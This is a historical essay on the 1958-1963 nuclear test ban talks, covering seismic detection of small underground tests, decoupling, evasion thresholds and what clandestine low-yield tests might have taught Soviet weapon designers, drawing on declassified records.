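# How Much Verification Is Enough: The Military Significance of Undetected Small Nuclear Tests

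## What was being banned, and why did hidden tests matter?

A nuclear test is the explosion of a nuclear device for measurement rather than war. The United States conducted the first one in 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in 1949. By the mid-1950s both were testing so often in the open air that radioactive fallout had become a political issue around the world. Between 1958 and 1963 the two countries and the United Kingdom tried but failed to negotiate a comprehensive test ban, a treaty against nuclear explosions of any size in any place. The treaty they signed in August 1963 banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but left underground testing legal.

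Governments feared that a state could break a ban by holding clandestine tests. It could set off small explosions underground, and no available monitoring system was certain to detect them all. Better instruments would help, but some explosions would always be too small to detect. Governments therefore had to decide whether the tests they would miss were worth worrying about.

### What a designer learns from an explosion

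The yield of a nuclear explosion is the energy it releases, usually measured in kilotons (thousands of tons of TNT) or megatons (millions of tons). The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kilotons, and tests have been both far smaller and far larger. RAINIER, an American test in September 1957, was the first underground explosion to keep its radioactive products fully contained. It yielded 1.7 kilotons, as Richards and Zavales report in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (1996; CTBT stands for comprehensive test ban treaty). The largest Soviet air test, in 1961, yielded about 57 megatons, more than thirty thousand times as much as RAINIER.

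Fission bombs get their energy by splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium. A thermonuclear bomb, or hydrogen bomb, uses a fission explosion as a trigger to fuse forms of hydrogen, and can release far more energy. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) puts the yield of the American BRAVO test of 1954 at a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb. Its fallout reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died, and the case did a lot to turn opinion against testing. Because the trigger of a hydrogen bomb is itself a fairly small fission device, a test of a few kilotons can be relevant to the design of a megaton weapon.

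Designers tested nuclear weapons mainly because calculations had proved wrong before. Time's *A History Of U.S. Testing* gives examples of what they wanted to know: how much smaller they could make a weapon without losing force, how much of a scarce ingredient they could leave out, and whether a changed shape would still work. Computers could answer most of these questions in theory, but the history of weapons was "full of embarrassing surprises". The Pentagon's handbook list, reproduced by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (2023), adds measuring the effects of explosions and checking safety or yield problems in weapons already in service.

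A new warhead takes at least half a dozen tests, according to *Reasons for Nuclear Testing* (Fetter, 1992), a review of what a ban would and wouldn't prevent. That figure describes American practice and applies to the refined warheads that the nuclear powers wanted. A state that tested secretly and accepted more doubt about its design might stop sooner. Fetter thought a competent state could build a crude first bomb and trust it without any test, and cites reports that Sweden had designed such a bomb in the 1950s.

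Even a successful series of tests produces only a design. A country must then manufacture the weapon in numbers, fit it to a missile or an aircraft, and put it into service before it can affect a war. Often the delivery system matters more than the warhead. Fetter argued that nearly all the American nuclear systems deployed in the previous two decades could have used warheads already in the stockpile. The MX missile, for example, could have carried those of the older Minuteman III. When Soviet air defences improved, the United States responded with cruise missiles, electronic countermeasures and stealth, none of which depended on a nuclear test. Fetter was sympathetic to a ban, and the American weapons laboratories thought testing was much more necessary than he did. But that disagreement doesn't change the need to produce and deploy a weapon after testing its design.

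It also matters whether the forces in question are strategic or tactical. Strategic weapons are those that each side could use to strike the other's homeland, carried by long-range missiles, bombers and submarines. Tactical weapons are for use on or near a battlefield and usually have lower yields. Burr and Montford describe pressure on both the Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations to end the pause in testing so that the laboratories could try out low-yield tactical weapons. Low-yield tests were also the easiest to hide. Much of the argument over cheating was therefore about whether better battlefield weapons, or anything else learned from small tests, would disturb the strategic balance. That balance is the relation between the two powers' nuclear forces, judged by what each could do to the other in war or threaten in a crisis.

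### Air, water and rock

A nuclear test in the open air is hard to conceal because it sends out pressure waves and a radio pulse and leaves radioactive debris that drifts for days. In the summer of 1958, scientists from East and West met in Geneva to assess how well these signals could be used to police a ban. Scoville's *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, which the CIA later declassified, reviews their conclusions. Ground stations 2,000 to 3,000 kilometres apart could pick up the debris of a one-kiloton explosion in the lower atmosphere, and underwater microphones could detect even small explosions in the oceans up to 10,000 kilometres away. Some of these methods need no access to the tester's territory. The National Academies recount that routine air sampling over the Pacific revealed the first Soviet test in 1949, which the United States had not been expecting.

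Burying the device deep enough eliminates nearly all of these signals. The debris stays in the rock, and only a tremor reaches the outside world, one of many, since earthquakes produce tremors every day.

Verifying a test ban requires both detection and identification, and the difference between them matters throughout the dispute. Detection means noticing that an event took place, and roughly where. Identification means establishing that it was a nuclear explosion rather than, say, an earthquake or a quarry blast. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment explains in the *Executive Summary* of its 1988 study of seismic monitoring that detection is easier. Seismometers can register very small motions, and the difficulty is background noise from wind, ocean waves and even rush-hour traffic. Identifying an event always requires a stronger signal than detecting it.

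In 1958 the experts accepted only one way of telling an explosion from an earthquake, which was to check the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground at every distant station should first move up. In an earthquake two blocks of crust slip past each other, and at some stations the ground should first move down. Noise can hide this first movement when the signal is weak. Richards and Zavales describe a more political problem, which is that at most stations anyone could reverse the recorded direction by switching a few wires. The Western experts would not rely on stations run by a potential cheat, and a long quarrel followed over who should staff the stations.

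The identification threshold is the yield above which a monitoring system will probably identify a test. It depends on the stations, the rock, and how hard the tester tries to hide the test. Below it, a network may well record the event, but analysts may still be unsure what it was. Negotiators also used "threshold" for the limit in a treaty that would ban only the larger underground tests. They set that limit in seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the ground signal in which one unit is a tenfold change in wave amplitude.

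The West wanted on-site inspection for ambiguous cases, meaning that foreign or international inspectors would visit the site of a suspicious event. According to Scoville, a team would look for recently used shafts or tunnels, excavations, and traces of supplies and instruments. If suspicion was strong, it might have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample. Scoville thought that without such visits nobody could positively identify even a high-yield explosion deep underground, because the state responsible could always call it an earthquake. His view fairly reflected what governments then believed, but it was too pessimistic about seismology. Seismologists had only one contained nuclear explosion to learn from in 1958, and their methods improved a great deal over the next ten years.

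### From the moratorium to the Moscow treaty

The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the others did. The Geneva experts finished their work in August and recommended 160 to 170 land-based control posts around the world. The day after they finished, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year and begin negotiations. All three powers hurried through a last round of explosions, and the talks opened on 31 October.

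The moratorium that followed was voluntary, with no treaty or inspectors. The American pledge expired at the end of 1959, according to the National Academies' *Nuclear Test Bans*. After that, Eisenhower promised only to give notice before resuming tests, though in practice neither side tested.

American officials concluded from new data and the theory of decoupling (muffling an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity) that the Geneva network would miss more tests than the experts had supposed. Early in 1960 the United States proposed to ban only underground tests above magnitude 4.75. The Soviet Union was willing to accept this if a further moratorium covered smaller tests. The two sides still had to agree on how long the moratorium would last and how many inspections there would be. In May, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the summit meeting that might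 have settled both points never took place.

John F. Kennedy, who became president in January 1961, revived the threshold plan without success. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would test again, and it began on 1 September. Within 60 days it had held 30 atmospheric tests, with a greater total yield than all previous tests combined. The United States responded with a small underground explosion on 15 September and resumed atmospheric testing the following April.

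This episode influenced everything that came later. The Soviet Union announced what it was doing and was not caught in a secret test, much as Scoville had predicted in 1958 when he wrote that it would abandon an agreement openly before it risked discovery. But a series that size takes a long time to prepare, and an American panel under the physicist Hans Bethe concluded that much of the preliminary research had taken place during the moratorium. American officials had not foreseen any of it. The U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* notes that some of them had also worried, before the announcement, that secret tests were already under way.

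On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed two draft treaties, one that banned all tests and required inspections, and one that allowed underground tests and required no inspections. The Soviet Union rejected the first because inspectors might spy and the second because testing would continue. Two months later the Cuban missile crisis gave Washington and Moscow a new reason to want an agreement, and the dispute over a comprehensive ban narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year on Soviet soil. Washington had once asked for 12 to 20, but lowered its demand to between eight and ten, and then to seven. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered two or three. The gap was partly due to a misunderstanding. Soviet officials believed that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had offered two to four in a private conversation, held without an interpreter, while Dean insisted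 he had said eight to ten. Some participants thought five was the obvious compromise, but neither Khrushchev nor President Kennedy felt politically safe enough to propose it.

The two sides were similarly deadlocked over "black boxes", sealed automatic seismic stations that would have replaced staffed posts. The Soviet Union would accept three, and the United States wanted eight to ten. Khrushchev's dislike of inspectors was at least partly sincere. Burr and Montford quote his memoirs, in which he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

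On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections and agreed to a treaty that left out underground tests. Talks began in Moscow on 15 July and took ten days. Ministers signed the treaty on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 to 19 on 24 September, and it came into force on 10 October. Article I, in the UK Foreign Office's *Treaty banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* (1964), forbids nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water. It forbids them anywhere else only if they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders, so underground tests of any size were lawful if their debris stayed within those borders. Over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week.

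### What no offer could close

Kennedy told Americans in the *Address to the Nation on the Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that the agreement "prohibits only those tests that we ourselves can police". This was nearly true, though he admitted in the same speech that a test millions of miles out in space might go undetected. He argued that a violator would gain too little from such a test to make it worthwhile. Few people worried about tests in deep space, but small underground tests were harder to dismiss because, as the National Academies later observed, the underground environment is the best suited both to concealment and to evaluating how weapon components perform.

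None of the systems proposed in those five years would have solved the problem. In 1958, Western scientists outlined a network of about 650 stations, meant to identify nine in ten underground events of one kiloton or more. The Soviet side had proposed around 100 stations, and the two sides settled on a system smaller than the Western one, designed for five kilotons. Even the 650 stations would have left explosions below one kiloton unidentified. Inspections, whether seven or twenty a year, could have reached only some of the events that the instruments could not identify.

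The *Executive Summary* notes that every network has a level below which it cannot catch violations with high confidence, but that a total ban may still be in a country's interest if its benefits outweigh the violations the network would miss. People have continued to disagree about whether the benefits are large enough. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2008), supporters of a later ban maintained that any test small enough to escape notice would be too small to affect the strategic balance, while opponents were convinced that clandestine tests could put the United States at a serious disadvantage.

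Choosing between them depends on the answers to four questions. How large an explosion could the Soviet Union have hidden? What could its designers have learned from explosions of that size? Would that knowledge, once used in deployed weapons, have changed what Soviet forces could do against American ones? How likely did discovery have to be before Soviet leaders would decide against testing in secret? The last answer depends partly on the second, because a designer who needs half a dozen tests has to avoid detection every time.

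## How small a test could the Soviet Union have hidden in 1963?

In February 1963 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff (1963), advising the Pentagon's civilian leaders on a test ban, estimated that American instruments could detect underground events in the Soviet Union down to about seismic magnitude 4.0. They wrote that a signal of that size would be produced by 1 kiloton in granite, 2 kilotons in tuff (a soft rock of compacted volcanic ash), 11 to 22 kilotons in alluvium (loose sediment), or perhaps 50 to 100 kilotons in a large underground cavity. The same reading could therefore come from a device with a fifteenth of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb or from one with several times its yield.

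The Joint Chiefs used these figures to argue against the treaty terms then under discussion, but most of the figures match what other American officials were giving at the time. The errors came mostly from assumptions that the whole government shared.

### From yield to magnitude

To assign a magnitude, a seismologist measures how strongly the ground moved at a station and corrects for distance, since waves weaken as they travel. Charles Richter built the first such scale for southern California from a curve of wave amplitude against distance. The curve let him convert any reading into what a seismometer 100 kilometres from the event would have recorded, as the National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) explains.

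The correction is less simple over longer distances. Richards and Zavales describe a "shadow zone" roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres from a shallow event, where a deep layer of slower rock spreads the waves out and weakens the signal. The signal becomes strong again beyond 2,000 kilometres, so stations outside the Soviet Union could detect events inside it. In 1959 American and Soviet scientists argued over whether to count shadow-zone readings when calculating magnitudes for two Nevada tests. The Americans counted them, which lowered the average magnitude and so raised the yield that any given magnitude seemed to indicate.

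Seismologists relate yield to magnitude with a formula of the form *m = a + b* log *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and the logarithm is base ten. The constant *a* is the magnitude of a 1-kiloton explosion, and *b* is usually about 0.8, so a device with ten times the yield makes waves only about six times as large.

The value of *a* depends partly on the rock around the device. American scientists found that a test in alluvium gave a signal one-seventh as large as a test in tuff and one-fourteenth as large as one in granite, which roughly accounts for the spread in the Joint Chiefs' figures. But Richards and Zavales add that an explosion in alluvium would most likely leave a visible cavity at the surface. That cavity could have been photographed, so a test of 11 to 22 kilotons in alluvium would probably have been harder to hide than the seismic figures alone imply.

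The value of *a* also depends on the path the waves take to distant stations, because some regions of the crust and upper mantle absorb much more wave energy than others. In 1963 this was the larger source of error, because nearly all the American data came from Nevada.

### A test among the earthquakes

Sykes and Evernden explain in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban* that an explosion sends out seismic waves nearly evenly in all directions, while an earthquake sends them out unevenly. To identify an event as one or the other, analysts need good records from stations on several sides of it, and a small event may not provide them.

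In March 1961 a panel under James Fisk, who had led the American experts at Geneva, reported in the *Letter from Fisk to McCloy, March 21* that nobody knew how to identify an underground explosion from its seismic signals alone. The stations could only show that some events were earthquakes. Any secret test would be among the remaining events, so their number mattered a great deal.

The Joint Chiefs took their count from the Air Force centre that ran the American detection network. It expected about 170 shallow events a year in the Soviet Union at the 4.0 level. Analysts could identify 20 of them as earthquakes by the direction of first motion, but could not reliably identify the other 150. Half of those 150 would show some indication of depth, which pointed to a natural cause because nobody could drill that far down, though the indications varied in reliability. The other 75 would show no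 sign of natural origin. *Progress in Nuclear Test Detection* (1963), a newsletter article from the Federation of American Scientists, reports that witnesses gave Congress the same counts in public a few weeks later.

U.S. officials disagreed about which of these numbers mattered. Officials at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which had drafted the treaty terms, thought that geography and intelligence could reduce the suspicion attached to many events, since an event under deep water or in very remote country was less likely to be a bomb. The Joint Chiefs insisted on treating all 150 as suspicious. They argued that if the United States ruled out Arctic events because testing there was difficult, the Soviet Union would have a reason to test in the Arctic. That is a good argument against announcing a rule that exempts certain places, but it doesn't show that all 150 events were equally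 likely to be explosions. Inspectors could still have given priority to the events that were more likely to be explosions.

The Soviet Union could therefore have tried to hide a test in two ways. It could have fired a device too small for the network to detect, or it could have fired a larger one that the network would record and hoped that the event would remain unexplained. The yields the Joint Chiefs listed apply only to the first method. How far the Soviet Union could have exceeded them depended on its chance of escaping inspection, which a later section covers.

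### What Vela changed

These counts came from Vela, a Pentagon programme begun in 1959 to research the detection of nuclear tests, and were already a big improvement on earlier estimates. Richards and Zavales report that the earlier estimates were extrapolated from the records of 1932 and 1936, and gave about 600 shallow Soviet earthquakes a year above magnitude 4.0 and 100 above 4.75. With newer data, seismologists reduced these to 170 and 40, so most of the earthquakes that had seemed to provide cover for a Soviet test did not exist.

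Vela also improved the instruments. Seismometers at the bottom of deep boreholes, away from surface noise, turned out to be five to ten times as sensitive, and scientists learned to filter noise from the combined records of many instruments. In 1961 Fisk's panel had credited the American network with detecting Soviet explosions above 5 to 10 kilotons in rock like that of the RAINIER test, which was tuff. Two years later the Joint Chiefs' figure for tuff was 2 kilotons. Witnesses at the 1963 hearings, as FAS summarised them, agreed that stations thousands of kilometres away could detect an explosion of several kilotons in any medium. (They evidently did not mean one inside a large cavity.)

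The Pentagon released the preliminary results on 7 July 1962, and within a week they embarrassed the government. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, reportedly said at Geneva airport that international stations inside the Soviet Union might now be unnecessary. The same day his superiors reminded him that Washington had decided neither to drop the stations nor to ask for fewer inspections, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the affair.

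They had some reason for caution, because Vela had improved detection much more than identification. First motion proved an unreliable way to identify explosions, because on many records it rises only gradually out of the noise. Locating events was also harder than expected. When the United States exploded a 3-kiloton device called GNOME in New Mexico in December 1961, analysts used the seismic records to estimate its depth at about 130 kilometres, but the actual depth was about 350 metres. By the criteria then under discussion, an estimate like that would have classed the explosion as an earthquake.

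Seismologists eventually learned to tell explosions from earthquakes by comparing two kinds of wave. Body waves travel through the earth's deep interior, and surface waves travel along its surface. An explosion produces much smaller surface waves than an earthquake with body waves of the same size. In June 1963 a group of seismologists published a comparison of more than 100 earthquakes and 35 explosions. Most of the earthquakes had produced surface waves five to ten times larger than the largest from any explosion. Khrushchev gave up on a comprehensive ban the following month, so the finding came too late to affect the negotiations. Richards and Zavales judge that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963, without the global network that the Geneva experts had planned. The 150 unidentified events were real, but that count depended on a method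 that seismologists were about to replace.

### The big hole

The Joint Chiefs' highest figure, 50 to 100 kilotons, depended on decoupling, which means exploding the device in a large cavity to weaken the seismic wave. Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute close to the Air Force, proposed the idea in early 1959. When a device explodes packed tightly in rock, much of its energy melts and permanently deforms the rock, producing a strong seismic wave. In a large enough cavity, most of the energy raises the pressure of the gas inside. The walls flex and spring back, and the wave is much smaller.

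Latter calculated that a country that cheated could reduce the signal by a factor of up to 300. A government panel on seismology thought a factor of ten was more likely. When Latter and Hans Bethe presented the theory at Geneva later that year, Bethe recalled, "the Russians seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole." The Soviet scientists eventually accepted the theory but pointed out that nobody had shown it would work in practice. Some of their colleagues were offended that a country negotiating a ban was inventing ways around it.

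Fisk's panel took the smallest yields that a planned network could detect after four years, 0.9 to 3.3 kilotons, and multiplied them by a decoupling factor of 300 to get an alarming 270 to 1,000 kilotons. The panel noted in a footnote that it had ignored the feasibility and cost of the cavity. Elsewhere in the report, it estimated that a 50-kiloton decoupled test would take two to five years to prepare, and that decoupling would make testing at that size three to five times as expensive. It believed that existing cavities could muffle about 3 kilotons.

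In 1963 nobody had yet tried to muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. The United States did so in 1966 with Sterling, an explosion of 0.38 kilotons in a Mississippi salt dome. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) reports that the cavity reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 72, compared with the 125 predicted by a calculation just before the test. Analysts have used a factor of about 70 ever since, although it comes from one very small explosion. In the only larger case on record, the Soviet Union exploded 8 to 10 kilotons in a cavity at Azgir, in what is now Kazakhstan, in 1976. The cavity was too small for an explosion of that size, so it reduced the signal by a factor of only 12 to 15, and stations as far away as Canada recorded the event.

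The National Research Council also used the Azgir data to estimate what full decoupling would achieve in the same salt. A 1-kiloton explosion would register magnitude 2.4, and a 10-kiloton explosion 3.4. If the trend continued, a fully decoupled test would need about 40 kilotons to reach 4.0, so the Joint Chiefs' figure of 50 to 100 kilotons was not absurd as arithmetic. But a suitable cavity is hard to make. An earlier nuclear explosion could create one, but it would have to be 14 to 20 times larger than the test being hidden, and everyone would notice it. Dissolving a cavity out of salt takes enormous amounts of water and leaves enormous amounts of brine to dispose of. Digging one in hard rock leaves spoil to hide, and cracks in the rock can let radioactive gas escape. Large cavities also tend to collapse. According to the Council, experts generally agree that decoupling is impractical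 above 10 kilotons.

American experience suggests that even much smaller projects were hard. In September 1962, U.S. planners thought that a cavity for a 0.1-kiloton shot would take a year and cost $3.2 million. Richards and Zavales report that by 1965 the planners had spent more than that and had not started digging, even though they had no need to keep the work secret.

Decoupling was also hard to combine with hiding a test among earthquakes. A large cavity is easiest to make in thick salt, but earthquakes are rare in most regions that have it, so even a faint tremor there would attract attention.

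### Nevada rock and Soviet rock

In 1960 American officials read magnitude 4.75, the limit in their proposed threshold treaty, as about 19 or 20 kilotons. They were using a formula based on Nevada tests, roughly *m* = 3.9 + 0.67 log *Y*. Khalturin, Rautian and Richards (1998), in *The Seismic Signal Strength of Chemical Explosions*, give two later formulas that rest on far more data. For well-contained explosions below the water table in Nevada,

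*m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*,

and for the main Soviet test site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan, where the rock is hard and geologically stable,

*m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*.

At Semipalatinsk, then, a magnitude of 4.0 means that log *Y* = (4.0 − 4.45) / 0.75 = −0.6, and *Y* is about 0.25 kilotons. The same calculation for Nevada gives about 1.3 kilotons. Repeating it for the other magnitudes that officials discussed gives these yields:

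| Magnitude | Formula in use in 1960 | Later Nevada formula | Semipalatinsk formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1.4 kt | 1.3 kt | 0.25 kt |
| 4.2 | 2.8 kt | 2.2 kt | 0.5 kt |
| 4.75 | 19 kt | 11 kt | 2.5 kt |

An explosion at Semipalatinsk registers about half a magnitude unit higher than one of the same yield in Nevada, so its seismic waves are about three times as large. At magnitude 4.0, applying the Nevada formula to a Semipalatinsk test would overstate the yield the Soviet Union could hide by a factor of five. The Joint Chiefs' figure for granite, 1 kiloton, was about four times too high for a site like Semipalatinsk.

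The error also exaggerated the number of earthquakes that could hide a test. The Americans assumed that a 2-kiloton Soviet test would register about magnitude 4.0, making it one of 170 events a year. In hard Kazakh rock it would have registered nearly 4.7, close to the level at which Vela counted only about 40 events a year. By the summer of 1962, American officials expected that only 10 to 15 Soviet events a year of magnitude 4.75 or above would remain unidentified.

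By any of the three formulas in the table, raising the detection threshold from magnitude 4.0 to 4.2 at most doubles the yield that could go undetected. The table therefore does not support the Joint Chiefs' warning that an interim network with a threshold of 4.2 would miss tests "several times" larger than a network with a threshold of 4.0 would.

American scientists had seen hints of the problem. In 1960 the Soviet Union set off 660 tons of TNT underground in Kirgizia and reported that the signal matched that of a 5-kiloton explosion under RAINIER's conditions. Latter said he did not accept this because the Soviet side had given no confirming details. Later data support the Soviet report, since both explosions would have had a magnitude of about 4.5. More evidence came from GNOME, a 3-kiloton explosion in salt in New Mexico, although analysts misjudged its depth. Earlier experiments had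 led them to expect a weaker signal from salt than from tuff, but GNOME produced clearly stronger signals than a 5-kiloton test in Nevada, and stations in Japan and Sweden detected it. The United States therefore had good evidence that Nevada was not typical fourteen months before the Joint Chiefs wrote their memorandum.

However, the full correction does not apply to the whole Soviet Union. Nuttli compared waves from 30 explosions at Novaya Zemlya, the Soviet test site in the Arctic, and put the difference from Nevada at only 0.2 magnitude units, which would make magnitude 4.0 equivalent to about 0.7 kilotons. Khalturin and colleagues note that the Semipalatinsk formula suits old, stable regions and may not hold where the crust is active, which is where the earthquakes occur. A Soviet planner who wanted to hide a test among earthquakes might therefore have had to use a region where the signal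 was weaker than at Semipalatinsk, and the Nevada figures may have been more accurate there.

### A threshold for the inspector and a threshold for the cheat

A monitoring network is more likely to detect a test with a higher yield, so "threshold" can refer to more than one yield. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, explained this to the head of the Senate's armed services committee in a top-secret annex, the *Letter From the Deputy Secretary of Defense (Gilpatric) to the Chairman*, while the Senate was considering the Moscow treaty in 1963. Suppose a country considers its monitoring good if it can identify a test three times out of four. Its identification threshold is the yield at which it can do so. A violator testing at that yield has only a one-in-four chance of escaping identification. To have a three-in-four chance, the violator must test at a substantially lower yield,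 which Gilpatric called the "threshold of evasion".

He gave no figure for the gap, but a hypothetical case shows how large it might be. Suppose the chance of identification falls from three quarters to one quarter as the magnitude drops by 0.4 units, which is about the uncertainty American seismologists put on the magnitude of RAINIER. By the Semipalatinsk formula, a cheat would have to cut the yield by a factor of more than three to lower the magnitude that much. A network with an identification threshold of 1 kiloton would then have an evasion threshold of about 0.3 kilotons, and a cheat who wanted a nine-in-ten chance of escaping identification would have to test at a still lower yield.

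McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had made a similar point a year earlier, in a meeting transcribed in *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001). When Kennedy remarked that the new Vela results would make cheating quite risky for the Soviet Union, Bundy agreed but reminded him that "they can always lower the threshold way down", meaning that the Soviets could test smaller devices to reduce the risk of detection. Bundy saw this as a limit on what better seismology could achieve. But each reduction in yield would also reduce what the Soviets could learn from a test.

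The Joint Chiefs' 1963 figure of magnitude 4.0 was a threshold for detection, not identification, and American officials usually quoted such thresholds for a 60 to 90 per cent chance of success. The Joint Chiefs nevertheless wrote of tests in the low kiloton range "without fear of detection". If a Soviet planner had relied on their table and fired 1 kiloton in granite, American instruments would probably have recorded the test, but it might have remained one of the 150 unidentified events. Gilpatric's underground figures, about 1 kiloton in hard rock and 10 to 20 in dry alluvium, were also for detection, and he conceded that the network had only a limited ability to tell explosions from earthquakes.

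A cheat also does not know where the detection thresholds are. Corden, writing about later networks, notes that a test below a stated threshold may still be detected, and that a cheat must also worry about surveillance whose chance of success nobody can calculate. Fisk's panel expected the same uncertainty to affect Soviet officials, who did not know how good American intelligence was and would probably overestimate it. The Joint Chiefs opposed declassifying the American network partly because they did not want the Soviet Union to have precise knowledge of it. A Soviet planner who had seen their table could have tested closer to the detection limit.

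## What could small hidden tests have added to Soviet weapons?

A Soviet tester in the early 1960s would have had to keep most explosions to a few kilotons or less to avoid detection. American scientists and officials tried several times to work out what Soviet designers could learn from tests of that size. They knew Soviet weapons mainly from the signals and debris of earlier tests and filled the gaps with American experience. Fisk's panel, whose March 1961 report covered weapons as well as detection, admitted that its forecasts for the Soviet Union rested largely on American design principles.

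### Weapon by weapon

The panel considered several levels of Soviet cheating: underground tests of up to 1 kiloton, up to 5, or up to 50 with the help of decoupling, and, at the most ambitious level, additional tests of up to 200 kilotons in outer space. It assumed that the United States would obey the ban but continue calculations and laboratory experiments that released no more nuclear energy than a ton of TNT. A country would therefore gain from cheating only what it could not learn from such calculations and experiments. Censors removed most of the yields and weights before the government released the report, but the main conclusions for each type of weapon remain.

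Small tests could have helped tactical weapons most. The panel thought Soviet designers could achieve all the improvements then foreseen in tactical weapons of up to 20 to 50 kilotons without testing above 1 kiloton. They could also learn to use as little fissile material (the plutonium or enriched uranium in a bomb) as possible, which would more than make up for any Soviet shortage of it. Lowering the detection threshold from 5 kilotons to 1 would not have prevented any of these gains.

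For strategic weapons, the usual measure of progress was the yield-to-weight ratio, the energy a warhead releases per kilogram of its weight. A lighter warhead of the same yield allows a smaller, more mobile missile, or leaves room for decoys. Small tests helped less in improving this ratio. Even with maximum evasion, the Fisk panel expected no significant advance in some weight classes, and the Soviet gains it did expect were apparently in the lighter ones. In March 1958, a National Security Council working group under Hans Bethe had judged that a light hydrogen warhead would probably need a test at a substantial fraction of its full yield, such as a quarter. For a one-megaton warhead that means 250 kilotons, five times the largest underground test in the Fisk panel's scenarios. But the working group noted that a country could still improve a large weapon by improving its fission trigger.

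Secrecy would also have added expense and delay mainly to larger tests. Fisk's panel thought that a clandestine shot too small to need decoupling might cost about twice as much as an open one and take hardly any longer. Decoupled tests of 50 kilotons would cost roughly $7 million each if the tester used one hole for three shots, and contamination would close the hole for at least six weeks after each shot. Tests in deep space would cost about $100 million to prepare, plus $10–12 million per launch.

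Secrecy would not deprive designers of much data, either. Harold Brown, then a physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory, and Bethe had made this point in 1958 in an appendix to the *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC*, a set of papers for the National Security Council. They wrote that instruments in the rock at RAINIER had measured the yield to within about 10 per cent. They expected secrecy to add at most a few million dollars to the cost of each shot. Most of that would be for instrument bunkers, because firing several devices near the same bunker would arouse suspicion, and a cheat might have to build a new one each time.

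### Three to four years, but no hurry

In the summer of 1961, while the testing moratorium was still in force, Kennedy asked for technical advice on whether to resume American tests. The Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing (1961), chaired by the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky, endorsed nearly all the relevant parts of the Fisk report, but its own conclusions look hard to reconcile. It said that if the United States abstained while the Soviet Union tested secretly underground, the Soviet Union could gain technological superiority in nuclear weapons "in as little as three to four years of extensive testing". But it also thought surprises were very unlikely in the yield-to-weight ratio of strategic warheads, though quite possible in tactical weapons, and it found none of the proposed American tests so urgent that a reasonable delay in deciding would be critical.

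These conclusions are consistent because the estimate of three to four years describes a long, one-sided programme. The United States was ahead in 1961, and the panel expected it to stay ahead for some time if neither country tested. To overtake it, the Soviet Union would have to test for years with no American response. Putting off American tests for a few months would matter little by comparison. The panel gave the example of small weapons that would kill mainly by neutron radiation, which the press called neutron bombs. On the most optimistic estimate, the first one could not enter the stockpile before 1965, and delaying tests by a year or two would hardly change that date.

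A country could also gain superiority without discovering anything surprising. The 1958 working group had noted a practical limit to the yield of a warhead of a given weight. The United States was already close to that limit for heavy warheads but far from it for light ones. Designers could see what improvements were left, and a country that kept testing could make them while its rival made none. Improvements in the economical use of fissile material were harder to forecast, because the limits were "set more by ingenuity than by laws of nature". Work on tactical weapons consisted largely of such improvements, so the Panofsky panel had good reason to expect more surprises there.

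In the panel's report, "superiority" meant better warhead designs, which did not by themselves mean stronger forces. Panofsky made this distinction on 8 August, when he summarised the findings for Kennedy and his advisers. According to the National Security Council minutes, he said that a test ban limited American development, but that improvements elsewhere could largely compensate. He added that the limits would still weaken the country in the long run, though the matter was not critical in the short run.

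Harold Brown, by then the Pentagon's director of research, made the best objection. In *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering (Brown)*, Brown (1961) agreed that a few more months would probably do no harm. But he objected that nobody knew whether the Soviet Union had been testing secretly since November 1958, and that if it had, most of the three to four years had already passed. He wanted the panel to count the time "from whenever they start(ed)".

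Bethe, Foster and colleagues (1962), in *Report of Foreign Weapons Evaluation Group, January 16*, studied debris from the open Soviet tests that began three weeks later. They concluded that three of the bombs, with yields from 1.6 to 2.7 megatons, were apparently proof tests of devices from 1958. The Soviet Union had also used the series to test various improved fission devices, several with yields of only a few kilotons. If it had already spent three years perfecting small devices underground, it would have had less reason to test so many in the open. This doesn't rule out the occasional secret test, but it is some evidence against the extensive programme that Brown feared.

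### Below 3 kilotons and below 10

In the appendix to their February 1963 memorandum, the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited a consensus between the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed American nuclear weapons, that scientists could effectively study most of the important principles of weapons in tests below 3 kilotons. With a limit of 10 kilotons, they could go considerably further.

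| Area of work | Below 3 kilotons | Below 10 kilotons |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical and defensive weapons | Low-yield tactical systems; very cheap, relatively clean weapons | Specific weapons for tactical, air-defence or anti-submarine use |
| Hydrogen bombs | Triggers for light missile warheads; tests of several components together | Complete development of most triggers; mock-ups of larger weapons |
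| New types | Possible all-fusion weapons | No further entry |
| Effects and vulnerability | Hardened triggers; some underground experiments on weapon effects | No further entry |

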